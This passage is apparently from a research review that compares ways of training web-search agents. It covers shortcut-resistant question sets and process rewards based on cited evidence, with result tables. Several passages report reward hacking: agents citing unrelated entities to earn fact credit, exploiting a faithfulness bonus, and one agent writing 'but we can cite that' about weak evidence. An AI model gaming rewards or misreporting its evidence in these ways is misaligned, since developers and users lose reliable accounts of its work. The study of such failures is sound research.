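To remove searchable names, *Iris* replaces every entity in the question, apart from the answer, with a description that omits its name and aliases but still fits only that entity. The unique fit protects against ambiguity, but it can create a new shortcut. If the Lomako question also described the bonobo as the ape that lives only south of the Congo River, an agent could identify the bonobo from that clue and ignore the reserve. FORT instead uses clues that are vague individually and identify the answer only in combination. *Iris* reports no comparison of agents trained with and without the rewording, so the rewording's effect on training is unknown.

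### Vague clues and second answers

Making clues vaguer increases the chance that a second answer fits. One draft question in FORT asks for the director of a film with a three-digit running time in minutes whose digits add up to 10. FORT relaxed the clue so that the digits only have to add up to a multiple of 5. Between 100 and 199 minutes, 10 running times fit the original clue and 20 fit the new one. The same revision changed "shot down by the Soviet Union" to "shot down by a certain country during the Cold War". The other clues have to exclude all the additional films.

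To see how often this goes wrong, three annotators checked 150 finished questions and the original drafts of the 100 that FORT had rewritten.

| Questions (50 in each group) | Only one answer fits | Wording is unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 94% | 92% |
| Too easy, before rewriting | 96% | 98% |
| Too easy, after rewriting | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before rewriting | 72% | 74% |
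| Unsolved, after rewriting | 90% | 88% |

Removing shortcuts made two questions in 50 lose their unique answer and three more become ambiguous, but these differences are small enough to be chance. More than a quarter of the unsolved drafts had a second plausible answer, which is a clearer warning that a question may be flawed when a strong agent fails it. Among unsolved drafts, the audit covers only those that FORT repaired, and the ones that stayed unsolved could well be worse.

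*EvoBrowseComp* uses a vote to filter out questions that may have another valid answer. Six models answer each question three times, and the team discards the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers match each other but differ from the reference answer. That takes at least 15 matching answers, so a question would pass even if half of the attempts found a valid alternative. In a manual check of 400 questions, 90.8% were unambiguous and consistent with their evidence.

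### Do harder-to-shortcut questions train better agents?

FORT's best agent scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, up from 62.9% for the model it started from. But it learned by imitating successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 84.4%, so much of the improvement may come from having a strong teacher. The starting model matters too, since agents that started from two older models and trained on FORT's trajectories scored 77.2% and 79.8%.

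A fairer test kept the teacher, the starting model and the number of trajectories (3,000) the same.

| Training questions | Average searches | Round in which the answer appears | Answer named before evidence | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Six public datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Six public datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
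| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

When searches were equally long, the agent trained on FORT's questions scored 3.2 points higher. This supports the idea that avoiding shortcuts helps in ways other than making searches longer. However, the team ran each agent on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions only once, so the gap could be partly chance. The two sets of training questions also differ in topic and wording.

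None of this shows how FORT's questions would work with outcome rewards, when the agent tries its own routes instead of copying a teacher's and can be rewarded for taking any remaining shortcut. Questions with two valid answers would also do more harm than in imitation, because training can make a sound search less likely if it ends in the answer missing from the key. Imitation only leaves that search out of the training set.

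## Does rewarding the search as well as the answer help?

Rewarding the search has helped most on long questions with many clues. On BrowseComp, an agent trained with an outcome reward scored 18.9%, while one whose reward also counted supporting evidence scored 24.8%. Gains on ordinary multi-hop datasets are smaller and less reliable. In one controlled comparison on such datasets, a plain outcome reward had the best average in three of five settings, ahead of three methods that credit individual steps.

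A process reward depends on the quality of the search or reasoning steps, and developers usually add it to an outcome reward. However, agents have learned to score well on several measures of that quality without searching better.

### A reward for connected evidence

A multi-hop question already lists the facts that a sound search should confirm, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, turned this list into a reward. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop facts and puts a placeholder where an entity is hidden. The Lomako question would give two facts, with E₀ standing for the answer:

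- The Lomako reserve protects E₁.
- E₁ was formerly called E₀.

The agent has to end each attempt with an explanation that cites web pages. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, acts as the judge, and the scoring has three steps:

1. The judge looks for the name of each hidden entity in the explanation. A fact counts only if the agent has named all of its entities.
2. A program collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text supports each remaining fact.
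3. The program links each supported fact to the entities in it. It then starts from the answer and counts the facts it can reach through these links.

The fact score f is the number of connected facts divided by the number of facts in the question. The program reads at most 20 citations, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it finds. The method needs no answer key for the intermediate entities, because the judge checks the names the agent gives them against the cited text.

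The full reward is

R = (1 − α)·o + α·o·(f / f_max)

Here o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f_max is the highest fact score in the group. The main experiments use a weight α of 0.3. Attempts that run too long or break the format get 0.

Suppose two correct attempts have fact scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.8 is the group's highest. Their rewards are

0.7 + 0.3 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.775

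0.7 + 0.3 × (0.8 / 0.8) = 1

The first attempt, which probably took a shortcut, now ranks below the second. But it usually keeps a positive advantage, because wrong answers lower the group's average reward. In a group with two attempts of each kind and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1.23 for the better-supported attempts, +0.73 for the shortcuts and −0.98 for the wrong answers. Training still makes the shortcuts more likely, but less strongly than with an outcome reward, which would give them an advantage of +1.00.

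The shortcut gets a negative advantage only if the group's average is above 0.775. If s attempts earn the full reward, w are wrong and the rest take this shortcut, that requires

0.225·s > 0.775·w

The combined reward suppresses shortcuts only if there are at least 3.4 fully rewarded attempts for every wrong one. In a group of eight, this is possible only with one wrong answer or none, so the reward suppresses shortcuts mainly on questions that the agent nearly always gets right. This is useful because an outcome reward has no effect when every attempt is right. If all eight attempts are correct, but four are well supported and four take the shortcut, the combined reward gives the well-supported attempts an advantage of +1 and the shortcuts an advantage of −1.

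Dividing by f_max lets a poorly supported attempt earn the full reward. If every correct attempt has a fact score of 0.2 and no attempt scores higher, they all earn 1. The agent has to find a better-supported route at least once before training can favor it.

### What changed in the agents

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 of the blurred knowledge-graph questions from *DeepDive*. They first trained the models to imitate 832 trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. During reinforcement learning, each attempt could contain up to 64,000 tokens. They then tested the models at that limit and at 128,000 tokens.

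The table shows the percentage of answers the 30B model got right. The averages cover BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and two other sets of search tasks, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

| Training | BrowseComp, 64k tokens | BrowseComp, 128k tokens | Average, 64k tokens | Average, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
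| Then combined reward | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

The outcome reward improved the agent at the length it had trained on, but the gain disappeared when the agent could use more tokens. The drop from 20.5% to 18.9% on BrowseComp could be chance. The combined reward's 5.9-point lead is too large to come from the choice of questions, although the paper reports only one trained agent for each reward and model size. The 4B model showed a similar pattern on BrowseComp at 128,000 tokens, scoring 14.1% after imitation, 14.7% with the outcome reward and 17.5% with the combined reward.

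The agents also came to differ in how many tool calls they made. The number fell at first under both rewards, as the agents learned to stay within the length limit. It then rose slightly and fell again with the outcome reward, but kept rising with the combined reward. The agent trained with the combined reward also got slightly more training questions right.

The team compared the evidence behind correct answers on BrowseComp questions that all three 30B agents had solved within 64,000 tokens. These questions contain 10.1 facts on average.

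| Training | Pages cited | Facts with every entity named | Facts supported by cited pages | Facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then combined reward | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

All of these answers are correct, yet no agent connected much more than half of the facts. Agents connected fewer facts after outcome training and more after training with the combined reward. Part of the difference may come from how the agents report their searches, since pages they read but don't cite aren't counted. The combined reward also trained the agent on this measure. But the extra tool calls and higher benchmark scores suggest that the searches themselves improved too.

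One training question shows the difference. It asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead to the road from a fundraising body for three health organizations, through a hospital, a former capital city with famous stone buildings, a bus station and a highway. The agent trained on outcomes considered whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, then cited only the transfer of the road, which it called "the core". It correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" after 21 rounds. The agent trained with the combined reward took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and gave citations for the clues from the fundraising body onward.

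But more citations don't guarantee a careful search. In a BrowseComp question about a married pair of spies, one clue is that the husband accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent with the combined reward found an article in which an old acquaintance recognizes him. It identified the mismatch and wrote "but we can cite that". Its answer was correct, but the judge would have to detect that the article doesn't quite support the clue.

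The training also carried over to research reports, which have no single correct answer. On DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro grades reports, the 30B agent scored 37.5 after imitation, 39.3 with the outcome reward and 42.0 with the combined reward.

### Unconnected facts and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their reward on the 4B model. The table gives percentages at 128,000 tokens, and the averages cover the same four benchmarks.

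| Reward | BrowseComp | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (α = 0) | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| Combined, α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| Combined, α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Combined, α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the check for names | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| α = 0.3, without the check for connections | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, with fact scores also rewarded in wrong attempts | 13.3 | 27.1 |

Without the check for connections, the agent learned to exploit the reward by finding entities that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with its answer. In the question about the scenic road, for example, an agent could cite any charity that raises money for three health organizations. The cited page would support the fact, although the charity might be on a different continent from the road. Removing the check eliminated more than half of the combined reward's gain over the outcome reward.

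Rewarding facts in wrong attempts was worse than using no process reward. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and fully rewarded, one is wrong but has equally good support, and six run too long. The wrong attempt earns 0.3, above the group's average of 0.16, so its advantage is +0.41. According to Zhang and colleagues, such groups are common early in training, when few attempts succeed.

The reward also depends on the judge's accuracy. The team checked the judge's decisions by hand on ten trajectories and found three mistakes among 128 hidden entities (97.7% correct) and eight among 164 facts (95.1% correct). These trajectories came from the 30B agent before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't measure how accurate the judge is when an agent has learned to satisfy it.

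### Retrieval first, answers second

DeSA, developed by Wang and colleagues, who also counted deficient trajectories, rewards search and answering in separate stages. In the first stage, the agent is rewarded if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieves. In the second, it is rewarded only if its own answer is an exact match.

Across seven datasets, four of them multi-hop, DeSA averaged 36.3% exact match with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeSA averaged 41.8% and Search-R1 39.6%. For the smaller model, the share of trajectories with a missing, repeated or invalid search was 6.96% with DeSA and 23.36% with Search-R1. The smaller model's search results contained the answer for 64.5% of questions with DeSA, compared with 59.5% with Search-R1.

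The gains in accuracy are modest. The tiny Bamboogle dataset accounts for 1.6 points of the smaller model's 2.7-point gain. For the larger model, the choice of outcome-reward baseline affects accuracy more than DeSA does. A version of Search-R1 that started from a different Qwen2.5 model and used PPO averaged 43.1%, compared with 41.8% for DeSA.

The retrieval reward can discourage answering from memory, but it can't discourage every kind of faulty search. The table shows what the four hypothetical Lomako attempts would score under three rewards. For the combined reward, all four attempts are assumed to be in one group, to name the bonobo in their explanations and to cite the pages they found.

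| Attempt | Outcome reward | DeSA's first stage | Zhang and colleagues' combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound two-step search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-passage match | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Recall after an irrelevant search | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lucky guess from a list | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

DeSA's first stage gives the lucky guess the full reward because "pygmy chimpanzee" is on the list the agent retrieved. The reward is even less informative for yes/no questions, since the letters "no" appear in almost any English passage.

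Agents can also learn to retrieve answers without giving them. During the first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then dropped sharply, although the agent kept getting better at retrieving text that contained the answer. The first stage never rewards correct answers, so it did little to keep the agent giving them. Wang and colleagues therefore switch to the second stage just before the drop. When they switched later, the agent needed much more training to recover.

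They also trained the smaller model with both rewards at once, weighted equally. It averaged 35.0%, better than with the outcome reward alone but worse than with the two stages. Subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward for repeated or invalid searches made the searches tidier but reduced the final average from 36.3% to 34.7%.

### Rewards for faithful steps

VERITAS turns the faithfulness measures from *Beyond Correctness* into a reward. Zhou and colleagues add a small bonus to Search-R1's exact-match reward when the agent's reasoning properly uses what it has just retrieved. They use their smaller judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, to determine when to give the bonus, because Claude would be too slow and expensive.

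Giving this bonus a weight of 0.05 raised average exact match on the same seven datasets from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three further training runs gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the result is fairly stable, though the paper doesn't report similar repeat runs for the baseline. Adding a second bonus, for answers that follow from the agent's last piece of reasoning, gave 44.5%. Weights above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

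The share of steps that used the retrieved text properly rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. The model that gave the bonus also measured this improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to produce steps that model scores highly. The share of answers that appeared in the last piece of reasoning also rose, from 80.8% to 86.9%. This gives some independent support, because a program measured it by matching words and the agent got no bonus for it. Proper use of retrieved text rose by about 10 points on HotpotQA but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was lowest to begin with.

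The timing of the bonus had a large effect. Zhou and colleagues used only the outcome reward for the first pass through the data, then phased in the bonus. When they gave the bonus from the start, the faithfulness score reached 76.6%, but exact match was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the bonus.

The evidence that rewarding the search helps is ambiguous. Accuracy was no lower than with the outcome reward alone. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the early bonus gave much higher faithfulness than the delayed one (59.5% against 35.4%) and slightly higher accuracy. An independent judge would have to confirm the difference in faithfulness, but if it is real, a developer who cares about sound searches might prefer the early bonus.

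VERITAS would also give the single-passage match on the Lomako question its full bonus, since that attempt passes all the faithfulness checks.

### Penalties for poor queries

*SmartSearch* scores the queries instead of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues took the test they had used to choose trajectories for imitation, which passes a query only if it is necessary, new and successful, and used it to adjust the outcome reward:

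- for a correct answer, R = max(1 − γ·b, lower limit)
- for a wrong answer, R = min(γ·g, upper limit)

Here b is the number of poor queries, g is the number of good ones and γ is a fixed amount per query. If γ were 0.1 and neither limit applied, a correct answer after two poor queries would earn 0.8 and a wrong answer after two good queries would earn 0.2.

The training also introduces a small model that rewrites poor queries, and the agent continues from the rewritten query. The original and rewritten attempts go into the same group and differ mainly in the query and what follows from it.

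| Reinforcement learning method | Average exact match on four multi-hop datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 34.8% |
| GRPO with rewriting | 35.1% |
| GRPO with query scores in the reward | 35.8% |
| GRPO with both | 37.5% |

Scoring the queries added 1.0 point without rewriting and 2.4 points with it. Bamboogle accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points, so the improvement on the larger datasets is closer to one point in both cases.

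The model that scores the queries has 3 billion parameters, and its scores matched human judgments on just over 80% of the queries in 100 trajectories. If it wrongly marked one good query in five as bad, and its mistakes were independent, an agent that made three good queries would have a 49% chance of being penalized for at least one of them.

A larger problem is that an agent that answers correctly without searching earns the full reward, because it has made no poor queries to penalize. Wen and colleagues limit this by training on questions that remained unsolved after four tries, whose answers an agent is less likely to know already. But the reward can still favor filling in a missing fact from memory over making a query that might fail.

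Wen and colleagues praise one search that was probably faulty as an efficient use of the model's own knowledge. The agent had to find the year of the battle whose site made the archaeologist Douglas D. Scott known. It searched once and read that Scott had worked at the Little Bighorn in the mid-1980s. It then recalled that the battle took place in 1876 and answered correctly. The search was faulty unless the year appears in the part of the search result that they omitted. Whether to reward such a search depends on whether the developer wants quick answers or answers that a reader can check.

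### When the outcome reward does as well

The developers of these methods all compared them with baselines of their own choosing. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment with missing documents showed how training can reward guesses, instead ran four existing methods with the same data, software and completed Wikipedia collection. One was Search-R1, with a plain outcome reward. The others assign credit to individual steps:

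- GiGPO finds moments in different attempts where the agent was in a similar situation, and compares what it did next.
- Tree-GRPO starts several new branches from the middle of an attempt and compares how they end.
- IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer.

The table gives average exact match over 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, which is mostly single-hop. The query format is either Hermes, which the Qwen chat models could already use, or the simpler tags from Search-R1.

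| Starting model and query format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The outcome reward has the highest average in three of the five settings. But doubling the batch size in the fourth setting moved it from third place to first, so a difference of one or two points between methods means little. IGPO's scores of 29.7% and 33.8% are harder to attribute to such variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's estimate of the answer's probability may be too noisy to guide training.

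They also examined how the Qwen3-8B agents searched on 2,000 questions not used for training. At each step, they gave the untrained model the same search history and asked it for the next query. They measured how many of the gold passages each query found (recall) and how much of its results the agent had already seen (overlap).

| Training method | Searches per question | Recall, trained agent | Recall, untrained model | Overlap, trained agent | Overlap, untrained model |
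|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 2.00 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

Outcome training lowered recall by 4.5 points, so better answers didn't come from better individual queries. Some of the drop may reflect less repetition. If the first Lomako query finds the reserve passage and the second finds only the bonobo passage, each has a recall of 50%. A second query that found both would score 100%, although it would be repeating the reserve passage. But GiGPO raised recall by almost ten points with only slightly more overlap, so the queries could have been better without much more repetition.

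Each step-based method seems to have pushed the agent toward a particular habit. GiGPO gives a step less credit the further it is from the end of the attempt. If each remaining step multiplied the credit by 0.9, the first query of a two-search attempt would get 0.81 and the first query of a four-search attempt 0.66. The agent therefore has a reason to stop early. IGPO credits every search that makes the correct answer seem more likely, even if the agent then answers wrongly. Its agent kept searching through material it had largely seen before.

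IGPO's reward can also favor a shortcut. For the Lomako question, the bonobo passage alone may make "pygmy chimpanzee" much more likely, so the agent would earn credit for finding that passage even if it hadn't looked up the reserve.

### Why the two results can both hold

Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. tested different kinds of reward. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO still base the reward on whether the final answer is correct, and only divide the credit differently among the steps. IGPO adds a reward based on the model's confidence in the correct answer. None of the three checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The comparison therefore provides evidence against these ways of assigning credit, but little evidence about a reward that checks citations.

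The two studies also use different questions. Each question in the first study contains about ten facts, and an agent that skips most of them will often give the wrong answer. Most questions in the second study have two to four hops. Its test questions come largely from the same datasets as its training questions, so they are likely to contain the same shortcuts. An agent that has learned to copy the only suitable name from a passage can keep doing so in the test, so its exact-match score may barely rise even if its searches improve.

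The search budget affects how much a more thorough search can achieve. Agents in the second study could normally make up to four tool calls, while Zhang and colleagues print trajectories of 21 to 54 rounds. Their combined reward's average lead over the outcome reward grew from 2.6 points with 64,000 tokens to 6.0 points with 128,000. A larger budget didn't help on the easier questions. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the outcome-reward agent with up to 32 tool calls instead of four, it used only 5.4 searches on average and its score fell from 49.5% to 43.3%.

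Both studies found that outcome training can improve answers while some part of the search gets worse. The first found fewer connected facts behind correct answers, and the second found that queries became less useful.

A third study, *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a well-designed process reward can also help on the easier datasets. In it, a language model compares successful and unsuccessful attempts and writes down what distinguishes a good search. The program adds criteria that recur across questions to a shared list and drops them when they stop separating good attempts from bad ones. A judge then compares pairs of attempts on two criteria at a time, and the result slightly adjusts an F1 reward.

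The team tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, with Google as the search engine. With the added score, average exact match was 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than with the F1 reward alone. Accuracy as judged by a language model was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher, and a second, independent model showed the same trend. The added score also reduced the share of groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 40.7% of groups had identical F1 rewards, and 23.4% still had identical rewards after the score was added.

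*ARBOR* rewards good searching in wrong attempts too, unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues. The smaller weight probably explains why this does less harm. The adjustment is less than 0.1, so in a group of eight with one fully correct answer and no malformed attempts, the reward for an answer with an F1 of 0 stays below the group average of about 0.125. Such an answer can get a positive advantage when every attempt is wrong, but then it isn't competing with a correct answer.

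Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed checklist for each question, written from the question and its correct answer. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points for the smallest model, made no difference for the middle one and lowered it by 4.1 points for the largest. *Chaining the Evidence* succeeded with a list of facts that is also fixed and specific to each question, so those features alone can't explain the checklist's poor results. The list of facts more likely succeeded because the judge has to find each fact in a page the agent cited, and the fact has to lead to the answer.
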